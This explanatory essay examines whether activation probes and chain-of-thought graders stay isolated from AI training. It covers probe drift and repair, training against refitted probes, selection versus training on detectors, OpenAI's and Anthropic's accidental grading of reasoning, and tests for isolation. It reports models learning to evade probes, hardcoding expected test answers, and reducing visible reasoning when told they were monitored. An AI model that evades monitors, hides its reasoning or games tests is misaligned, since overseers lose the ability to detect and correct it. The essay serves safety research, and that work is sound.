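The most systematic measurements come from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* He trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models and scored them with the unchanged probes. Some updates were *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower precision. Others were fine-tuning with low-rank adapters to improve general instruction-following, refusals or the handling of private data. None of this training involved a monitor. The combinations of model, probe, layer and update gave 2,520 comparisons.

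| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| Adapters | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Adapters on a quantised model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The type of probe mattered nearly as much as the type of update. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of comparisons, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for the probe that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that looked unsafe. That last probe stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning was about refusals, so retraining a behaviour does not necessarily degrade the related monitor. However, the 8% is the least certain of these figures because that probe had the smallest test set.

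A small drop in AUC can also hide a larger drop in how many harmful requests a probe catches. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught fell by 10 percentage points at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Developers need such strict thresholds when dangerous cases are rare. Most of the probes read only the user's prompt. In a smaller check with 12 comparisons, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt, which is a bad sign for monitors of the model's own behaviour.

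Other papers report losses ranging from mild to severe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model lost about 8 to 10 points of AUC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training.

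On the favourable side, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from reasoning that a stronger model wrote. Reusing a probe depends on the new model encoding harmfulness similarly enough to the old one for the same linear classifier to work, which the paper calls the preserved-representation assumption. The 30-degree row above shows that a probe can still work after some rotation, so the transfer in the paper's title need not be surprising. The grading probes in RLFR also still worked after training.

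These differences probably reflect how far each kind of training moved the model, but the studies used different models, probes and tasks, so nobody can yet say how much fine-tuning is safe. However, Duan found that the damage is partly predictable from measurements on the original model. Using his predictor to choose which 30% of the probes to recheck caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did.

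### Repairing a stale probe

In most of these cases, the information was still in the activations. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. But new probes need new labels, which may be expensive. A cheaper repair is to run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the map's output.

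Duan tried this on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. Success required recovering only half of the loss, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' encodings of the same text.

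*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also restored its probes in all nine cases with a map of this kind. Rotation alone recovered only about half of what they had lost, so real drift is more complex than the single angle in the worked example. Developers can also describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. If the whole space rotates and developers recompute the anchors' activations, the angles between activations stay the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, probes that used one global set of anchors lost much less accuracy after fine-tuning. Probes with local anchors helped in the 3-billion-weight model but did worse than ordinary probes in a 7-billion-weight model.

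None of this helps if training removes the information the monitor needs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes such a case, in which an objective pulled a model's activations towards reconstructions of themselves. Newly trained probes lost accuracy as well as existing ones. A repair that maps new activations to old ones can only recover information that the new activations still contain.

### Training against a probe that keeps changing

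Refitting a probe puts no pressure on a model if the probe's score never affects training. The danger begins when developers use the score as a loss or reward, then refit the probe when it goes stale and continue training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on such training but worries more about refitting a probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, than about leaving it frozen. If a model learns to evade a frozen probe, developers can probably train another one afterwards. If they keep replacing the probe during training, he expects the model to end up with representations that are hard to probe at all. He also thinks, regretfully, that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

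In the worked example, the model can lower every score by 3 against a frozen probe while the two classes remain 3 standard deviations apart. A refitted probe moves its threshold by the same amount, so the shift helps the model only until the next refit. To keep evading refitted probes without changing its behaviour, the model must bring the two classes closer together. If each round of refitting led to a 5% smaller separation, the classes would be about 1.1 standard deviations apart after 20 rounds, and even a fresh probe would have an AUC of only 0.78.

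One commenter replied that Nanda had not shown why this should happen. The commenter distinguished between a model that improves its behaviour, one that changes its representations so that a new linear probe can still read them, and one that changes them so that no linear probe can. A model that has shifted once may well shift again, but repeated linear shifts are a reason to expect more linear shifts and do not imply a nonlinear one. So if it was reasonable to try the first probe, it should be about as reasonable to try the next.

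Nanda answered that repeated refitting applies far more optimisation pressure to "the property of being probeable". This is the better argument about incentives because it depends on what the changing probe rewards, whereas the commenter asked what could be predicted from a model's past shifts. It still doesn't settle what a model will do, because the model can also satisfy a refitted probe by changing its behaviour, which may be easier than hiding a concept from every linear classifier.

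*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this directly by passing gradients through the probe. The frozen probe failed as in the last row of the table, with harmful and benign text still separable. Refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction as the model changed. In the models trained against these refitted probes, fresh probes detected harmful text with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. The researchers also tried replacing the probe after every step with one fitted from scratch. Some later layers became harder to read, but the best layer still gave an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90.

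These results count against Nanda's prediction, but only for short training runs. Training lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, whereas a large reinforcement learning run may last for thousands. The researchers also refitted the probes to a fixed collection of labelled text. A model could satisfy such a probe by changing what it writes, without making the harmful examples in the collection any harder to recognise, which may be why monitoring still worked. The models' behaviour did change, but not always for the better. Asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers to harmful requests were disrupted text.

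People also disagree about whether a firewall would reduce the risk. Nanda is less concerned about using a probe's score only as a reward, without a gradient through the probe. Another commenter expected that to be worse, because a gradient would probably break only that probe, while a habit learned from rewards might evade many. Neither offered experimental evidence. Wong and colleagues' results show that rewards alone can shift activations, but they don't show how many other probes such a shift would defeat.

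### Choosing among finished runs

Suppose developers never train against the monitor, but train several models, discard those it flags and release one that passes. If 20% of runs produce a bad model, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, then the share of passing models that are bad is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%

If the monitor catches only 30% of bad models, the share is 15.6%. A different monitor could have led people to choose a different model, so noninterference fails even if every run had a perfect firewall. The monitor's influence is helpful here, though, since both figures are below the original 20%.

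*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post by mattmacdermott on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, argues that using a monitor to select among training runs is fundamentally better than training against it. In the post's example, developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals they intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If developers penalise failure during training, the training will probably produce that change, and a model that passes is still only about 10% likely to be aligned. If they save the test for the end and try another idea after each failure, a model that passes is 50% likely to be aligned, because 9% of all runs produce an aligned model that passes and another 9% produce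 a misaligned model that passes.

The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob uses the same test but announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, which gives people a reason to prepare, so the first person who wants the money looks up the translation.

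The argument is sound for independent attempts, but the 50% figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. If 20% work, a model that passes is 69% likely to be aligned. If none do, developers who keep trying will eventually find a misaligned model that passes. The overall chance that the passing model is aligned is then about 35%. Each failure is also evidence against the remaining ideas, so a developer who has discarded ten models should trust the eleventh less than if it had been the first.

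The post acknowledges that validation in practice is also a search, since developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. This search can favor models that pass the test without being aligned, though usually much less strongly than gradient descent would. A weak test also doesn't help much. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

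A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general rule that developers should always keep a good test out of training. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of aligned after passing = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

Training on the test usually reduces how much a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned, but it may also produce more aligned models. In the original example, the odds of alignment before the test are 1 to 9 and a pass multiplies them by 9, giving a 50% chance that a passing model is aligned. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but a pass now only doubles the odds. A passing model is then 57% likely to be aligned, so training was the better choice. If the share had stayed at 10%, a passing model would have been only 18% likely to be aligned.

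According to the reply, the share might rise because a model may be too weak to fake the test early in training, and the values it acquires then may persist. The reply also notes that developers can afford to discard only so many expensive runs. In the original example, they would need between five and six attempts on average to get one pass. These points refute the claim that holding the test out is always better, but they don't show that training on it is usually better. The experiments with frozen probes support the original worry, at least for probes, that a model can pass by changing very little.

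### Outer loops and hidden incentives

Selection becomes more like training when developers copy the surviving models and repeat the process. Suppose 80% of candidate models are good, 19% are bad in ways the monitor catches 90% of the time, and 1% are bad in a way it never catches. In each round, developers drop the flagged models and replace them with copies of the rest. If the monitor also wrongly flags a random 5% of good models each round, the undetectable kind grows from 1% to about 14% of the population after 50 rounds, even though no gradient passes through the monitor and no individual model learns to evade it.

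Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed experimentally that an outer loop of selection can reward behaviour that the ordinary training inside it does not. They studied systems that can change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its users more predictable. An incentive to do this is *hidden* if the system learns as though it did not exist. The incentive may still exist, meaning that the behaviour would improve performance, and changing the training method can expose it.

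In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Defecting represents the intended behaviour, because cooperating means giving up reward now to influence the future. The second test was to predict two random numbers, where a deliberately bad guess at one made the other easier to predict later.

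With ordinary training, the systems almost never used the hidden incentive. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often learned to cooperate or to make the bad guess, although the reward and the inner training rule had not changed. One reason is that the outer loop compares learners after several steps, when the earlier sacrifice has improved their results. Demski argued that ordinary prediction discourages manipulation because the benefit comes too late to reinforce whatever caused it. An outer loop that copies whole networks removes that protection.

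Some populations cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon was not the only cause. This was probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated last time and so to be receiving the benefit. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, failed for a similar reason in three of five runs. Setting an agent to value only the present therefore did not reliably make it ignore the future.

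The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in selection. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

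Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service where showing people a topic increased their interest in it and what they saw affected how likely they were to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained this way caused more change than others with the same accuracy. Below 60%, they caused less, so a test on weak recommenders could have made population-based training look harmless.

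None of these systems had a safety monitor, but developers also run an outer loop when they tune training settings or choose checkpoints by monitor score. Suppose a monitor learns from a model's outputs, and some runs happen to produce outputs that make it more lenient. A firewall keeps the monitor's gradient out of every run, but the lenient monitor still gives those runs better scores, so the developers copy them. Scoring each run with a monitor that learned from other runs would work like context swapping. A probe would then need another repair for drift, because different runs may encode the same concept in different directions.

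## How to test whether a monitor is isolated

A monitor can influence a model through gradients, rewards, shared weights, data and selection, and no single test covers all these routes. The table lists six tests that developers could combine, starting with the training code and ending with the finished model.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect gradients | A path from the monitor's loss to the model's weights | Rewards, data and selection | Possible with ordinary tools |
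| Trace data and rewards | Where a monitor's scores entered training, and what it read | How much difference this made | Done at OpenAI, after training |
| Train twin models | The monitor's total effect on whatever developers measure | Effects smaller than the variation between runs | Partly done at OpenAI; shuffling the scores is only a design |
| Fit fresh probes | Whether activations still carry the information | What caused a change | Done in small experiments |
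| Score the same text on a frozen copy | Whether new text or new activations changed a score | Whether the new text is more honest | Done in small experiments |
| Hold monitors back | Misbehaviour that the monitors used in training no longer catch | Blind spots that all the monitors share | Done to varying degrees |

### Checking the gradients

The simplest test is to run backpropagation on the monitor's loss alone and check the gradient for every capability weight. In PyTorch, the best result is `None`, meaning no path connects the weight to the loss. A zero is weaker evidence because it can occur even when a path exists, for example when the monitor's weights all start at zero. Engineers should therefore repeat the test with random monitor weights.

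A stricter version of the test compares whole updates. The engineer saves the complete state of the program, runs one update, restores the state and runs the same update with a different monitor. If the capability weights differ even in the last digit, the monitor has influenced them. In the earlier clipping example, this test would detect the difference between the slopes of 0.6 and 1, even though no gradient passed from the monitor to the model. The test requires a fully deterministic program, and a pass covers only that one update.

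Neither version would have caught the best-known failures of isolation, because those involved rewards.

### Tracing what the graders read

In reinforcement learning, a grader is a program, often another language model, that scores a model's attempts to determine its reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had been able to read models' chains of thought, which the company had meant to keep out of the reward. It discovered this by scanning past training runs with a new system that automatically detects such exposure. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, had seen an early draft of OpenAI's account.

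Redwood described similar earlier mistakes by Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to prevent this.

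In that post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem and noted that its models readily described their intent to misbehave. OpenAI's disclosure came later. Candid reasoning is therefore poor evidence that training has not affected the reasoning, even when experienced observers read it.

Redwood suggests two checks that could find such errors earlier. The first is to read 100 random samples of the exact text that goes into the reward function. If the auditor recognises every exposed sample, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9% when 8% of samples are exposed and about 78% when 1.5% are. When 0.01% are exposed, the chance is about 1%, and the auditor would need to read about 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%. Redwood therefore suggests focusing part of the audit on especially influential stages, such as the end of training.

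The second check is to change a model's reasoning, leave the rest of the transcript alone and see whether the reward changes. Software can do this for a very large number of samples. Comparing the grader's input before and after the change would be a cleaner test, since many graders give slightly different scores to the same input. If the grader doesn't receive the reasoning, the two inputs should be identical.

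This check holds the output fixed, so a grader can pass it and still make a model reason less openly through feedback spillover.

Redwood guesses that someone could have noticed Anthropic's larger error in a few person-hours, and that a process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. If so, the main obstacle was organisational. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

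### Whether the exposure changed OpenAI's models

Tracing shows whether a grader could read the reasoning, but not whether this affected monitorability. OpenAI looked for an effect in three ways and found no clear loss.

It first compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two versions of the blind grader with slightly different prompts. This rules out the reasoning having a large effect on the reward. However, Redwood points out that two blind graders could plausibly disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison might miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by access to the reasoning.

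OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the 13 evaluations behind the score. Some change a task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can tell that the change affected the answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify which solution method the model used, or predict a measurable property of the result, such as cheating. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so outsiders can examine how the score works.

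Finally, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments and checked particular properties of that reasoning. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change them. In all but one experiment, it graded reasoning in more samples than it had for any of the affected released models.

Redwood found no major problems with the score's methodology and mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern raised by news of the exposure. The remaining concern is about rare but important kinds of reasoning.

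Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. The grader would then penalize 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error. In a run of ten million attempts, the model would receive 150 penalties. It might learn to stop mentioning the goals but otherwise reason as before.

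This would hardly change OpenAI's score. Even if the suite tested for such remarks, losing one detection in a thousand would lower the score in the example only from 0.720 to 0.719. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the exposure suppressed this or other concerning reasoning.

In that scenario, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful act, because the model would still need to reason about what it was doing. But developers would lose evidence that the model had bad goals in the first place. Later models might also inherit the habit if developers trained them on this model's outputs.

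Even weak pressure on the reasoning can matter in a large training run. Redwood estimates that if the reasoning accounts for a fraction ρ of the variation in reward, training on N attempts changes the reasoning about as much as training on ρN attempts in which it accounts for all of the variation. With ρ = 0.001, ten million attempts would be equivalent to 10,000 such attempts. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training run may have used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them involved the grader, and access to the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the equivalent would be 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more than almost any published study of how quickly monitorability degrades has used.

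This scaling rule holds in theory for basic policy gradients with small steps, but Redwood knows of no strong evidence either way for real training runs. OpenAI knows the true size of the run and treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

The result also applies only to the models OpenAI examined. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most leading models followed instructions about their own reasoning less than 10% of the time. By October, Financial Express's *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reported 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra on reasoning of moderate length and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reduced its visible reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it.

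A decline like this does not prove that a monitor's scores leaked into training. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reports that an OpenAI study linked the loss of transparency to model architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. A model's poor control over its reasoning does not rule out a leak either, because a reward can suppress a kind of remark without the model deciding to hide it.

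### Training twin models

Developers can separate the monitor's influence from everything else by training the same starting model twice, with the same data and settings, but shuffling the monitor's scores in one run. Each score goes to a random attempt at the same task, so the scores keep their average and spread but no longer depend on what the model wrote.

In the three-answer example, the monitor's scores were 0, 0.9 and 0.1, so with shuffling each answer loses a third of a point on average. The average updates are then the same as without a monitor:

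| Answer | Update with real scores | Average update with shuffled scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.022 | −0.089 | +0.111 |
| Flagged cheat | −0.144 | +0.044 | −0.189 |
| Unflagged cheat | +0.122 | +0.044 | +0.078 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) The monitor helps the honest answer most, as its developers would hope, but the comparison also shows how much it promotes the unflagged cheat.

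Shuffling removes the information in the scores but leaves the monitor in place. If the monitor affected training in some other way, such as through a shared random number generator, it could affect both twins. A third run with no monitor would come closer to testing noninterference.

OpenAI carried out part of this test when it reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. One pair of runs is also weak evidence, because results can vary widely by chance, as they did between Zhou and Tao's random seeds. Even if the typical variation were only 10 percentage points, developers would need about 63 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Small laboratories can do that many runs with small models, but a company is unlikely to do so with its largest model.

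Rare remarks are somewhat easier to study, because developers can draw many outputs from each finished model. If one twin mentions a forbidden goal in 0.1% of outputs and the other in 0.05%, 50,000 outputs from each would contain about 50 mentions from the first and 25 from the second. That gap is unlikely to come from sampling alone, although it could come from chance variation between the two training runs. The developers must also know which remark to look for.

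### Fresh probes and frozen copies

Fresh probes can show that information survives in a model's activations, but the result depends on the examples used to train them. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the model could see the test it had to pass. The models learned to write the expected answer directly into the code. General deception probes had an AUC of about 0.99 before reinforcement learning and 0.38 to 0.66 afterwards, even when they were fitted after it. A new probe trained on examples of this cheat had an AUC of 1.00.

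One explanation is that the models no longer represented the cheat as deceptive. The share of their answers that called it acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. A developer who fitted only a new general probe would have wrongly concluded that the cheat had become undetectable.

The activations drifted about as much whether or not the reward included a probe. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the monitor look responsible for a change that ordinary training produced. To test isolation, a fresh probe needs to be compared with a matching one from a run with no probe in the reward.

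A frozen copy helps to locate a change. Let s(x, M) be the monitor's score when model M reads text x. The original model M₀ wrote x₀, and the trained model M₁ wrote x₁. The total change in the score splits into two parts:

s(x₁, M₁) − s(x₀, M₀) = [s(x₁, M₀) − s(x₀, M₀)] + [s(x₁, M₁) − s(x₁, M₀)]

The first bracket measures the effect of new text, and the second measures the effect of new activations on the same text. Suppose the score falls from 0.70 to 0.20, and the frozen copy gives the new text 0.35. Then 0.35 of the fall comes from the text and 0.15, or 30%, from the activations. Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation* found a similar split after rewarding models for harmful answers that a probe missed. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models read identical text.

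The split doesn't show whether the new text is honest. Some of the models Taufeeque and colleagues trained wrote deceptive text that scored low even on the original model, for instance by presenting the cheat as a sensible engineering decision. To distinguish this from real improvement, developers have to check the behaviour itself, for example by running the code on hidden tests.

### How many monitors to hold back

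A held-out monitor checks the finished model, and its scores never enter training. The strictest position is that every monitor of a model's internals or reasoning should be held out. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes the model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes its unaligned thoughts harder to detect. Mowshowitz's 2025 version is the rule that when a model produces an output X by a method M, and developers study M with a technique T, they may train on X but never on M or T.

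*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sets out the opposing case. It quotes Nanda, who argues that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, so whether internals should be off limits is an empirical question. It also quotes John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who accepts that similarity but draws the opposite conclusion and objects to training against detectors of bad outputs too. The post tentatively concludes that developers should train on some proxies, perhaps many, and save others for evaluation.

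Mowshowitz's rule is easy to follow and would have forbidden what happened by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it protects M less than it appears to, because training on X also changes M through spillover. Redwood suspects that this indirect pressure, more than the accidents, is the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on direct training, since fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models could do more harm.

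Under Daniel Kokotajlo's narrower rule, developers may train on some measures as long as they hold out others and do not train on anything remotely similar to the held-out ones. This rule seems better, but it depends on what counts as similar.

Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 cheats. If their errors are unrelated, the second misses about 10 of the 100 cheats that the first misses. If both learned from the same data, it might miss 60 of them. Training a model against the first monitor leaves mainly the kinds of cheating that monitor misses. The second monitor, which caught 90% of cheats before this training, would then catch about 90% of those that remain if the errors are unrelated, but about 40% if the monitors share 60 misses. Developers can measure how many misses the monitors share before training, although training may produce cheats that were not in the original 1,000.

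By this standard, probes may be safer to use in training than monitors of the chain of thought. Developers can hold back probes that read other layers or were trained on other data, and can fit new ones after training. But if a computation moves out of the written reasoning, every monitor that reads the reasoning misses it. People also rely on reading the chain of thought themselves, which nobody does with raw activations.

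The experiments on probes also suggest that a probe's score should enter training only as a reward, without a gradient, and preferably come from a frozen copy. Honest work also needs to earn a high reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that combining a strong probe penalty with a strong KL penalty for departing from the original model made honest solutions much more likely in all four models they studied. When the penalties were strong enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat. Wong and colleagues' results were less favourable, which is a reason not to treat any such recipe as reliable. A dissimilar monitor is still needed to check whether it worked.

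As some researchers point out, a monitor is useful only if someone acts on what it finds. Acting on an alarm can influence the next model, so no useful monitor can remain completely isolated.

But that influence varies a lot in strength. Investigating one alarm to find its cause usually has even less influence than choosing among training methods by their monitor scores. A sensible arrangement is to train on few monitors or none, use some to compare methods, and keep the best ones for deciding whether to stop. Developers should also record each use, because a monitor that has guided ten decisions is less independent than it was at the start.

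### Safety cases for training

Companies could make isolation part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Older safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's guidelines, published on September 29, 2026, extend the idea to training, but the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

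The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines tell developers not to show automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend reviewing training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. For oversight, they recommend storing transcripts where nobody can edit them afterwards and using a live monitor that can alert staff and pause a run automatically.

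Hiding the reasoning from graders would close the route that OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally left open. The guidelines only partly cover the indirect routes. A penalty for exploiting a task can still spill over from outputs into reasoning, and reviewers cannot see a trait that passes through apparently unrelated data. The permanent transcripts would help investigators trace which outputs later became training data, but the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover fine-tuning a later model on those outputs.

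A requirement to measure the result can catch a problem however it arose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now uses safety cases and evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A model must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage. This process would catch an indirect effect if the effect were large and the evaluations covered it, but OpenAI's own score could miss the rare suppression that worries Redwood.

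Outside assessors may provide a stronger check. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists the claims Apollo will assess, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and records of interventions in training.

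That access could let Apollo trace some indirect routes, because the first claim covers what training rewarded as well as what graders could read. But Mowshowitz objects that the assessors cannot read internal messages or speak freely to staff, and that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The accidental grading was a failure to follow those practices, and OpenAI found it only by checking what its training code had done.
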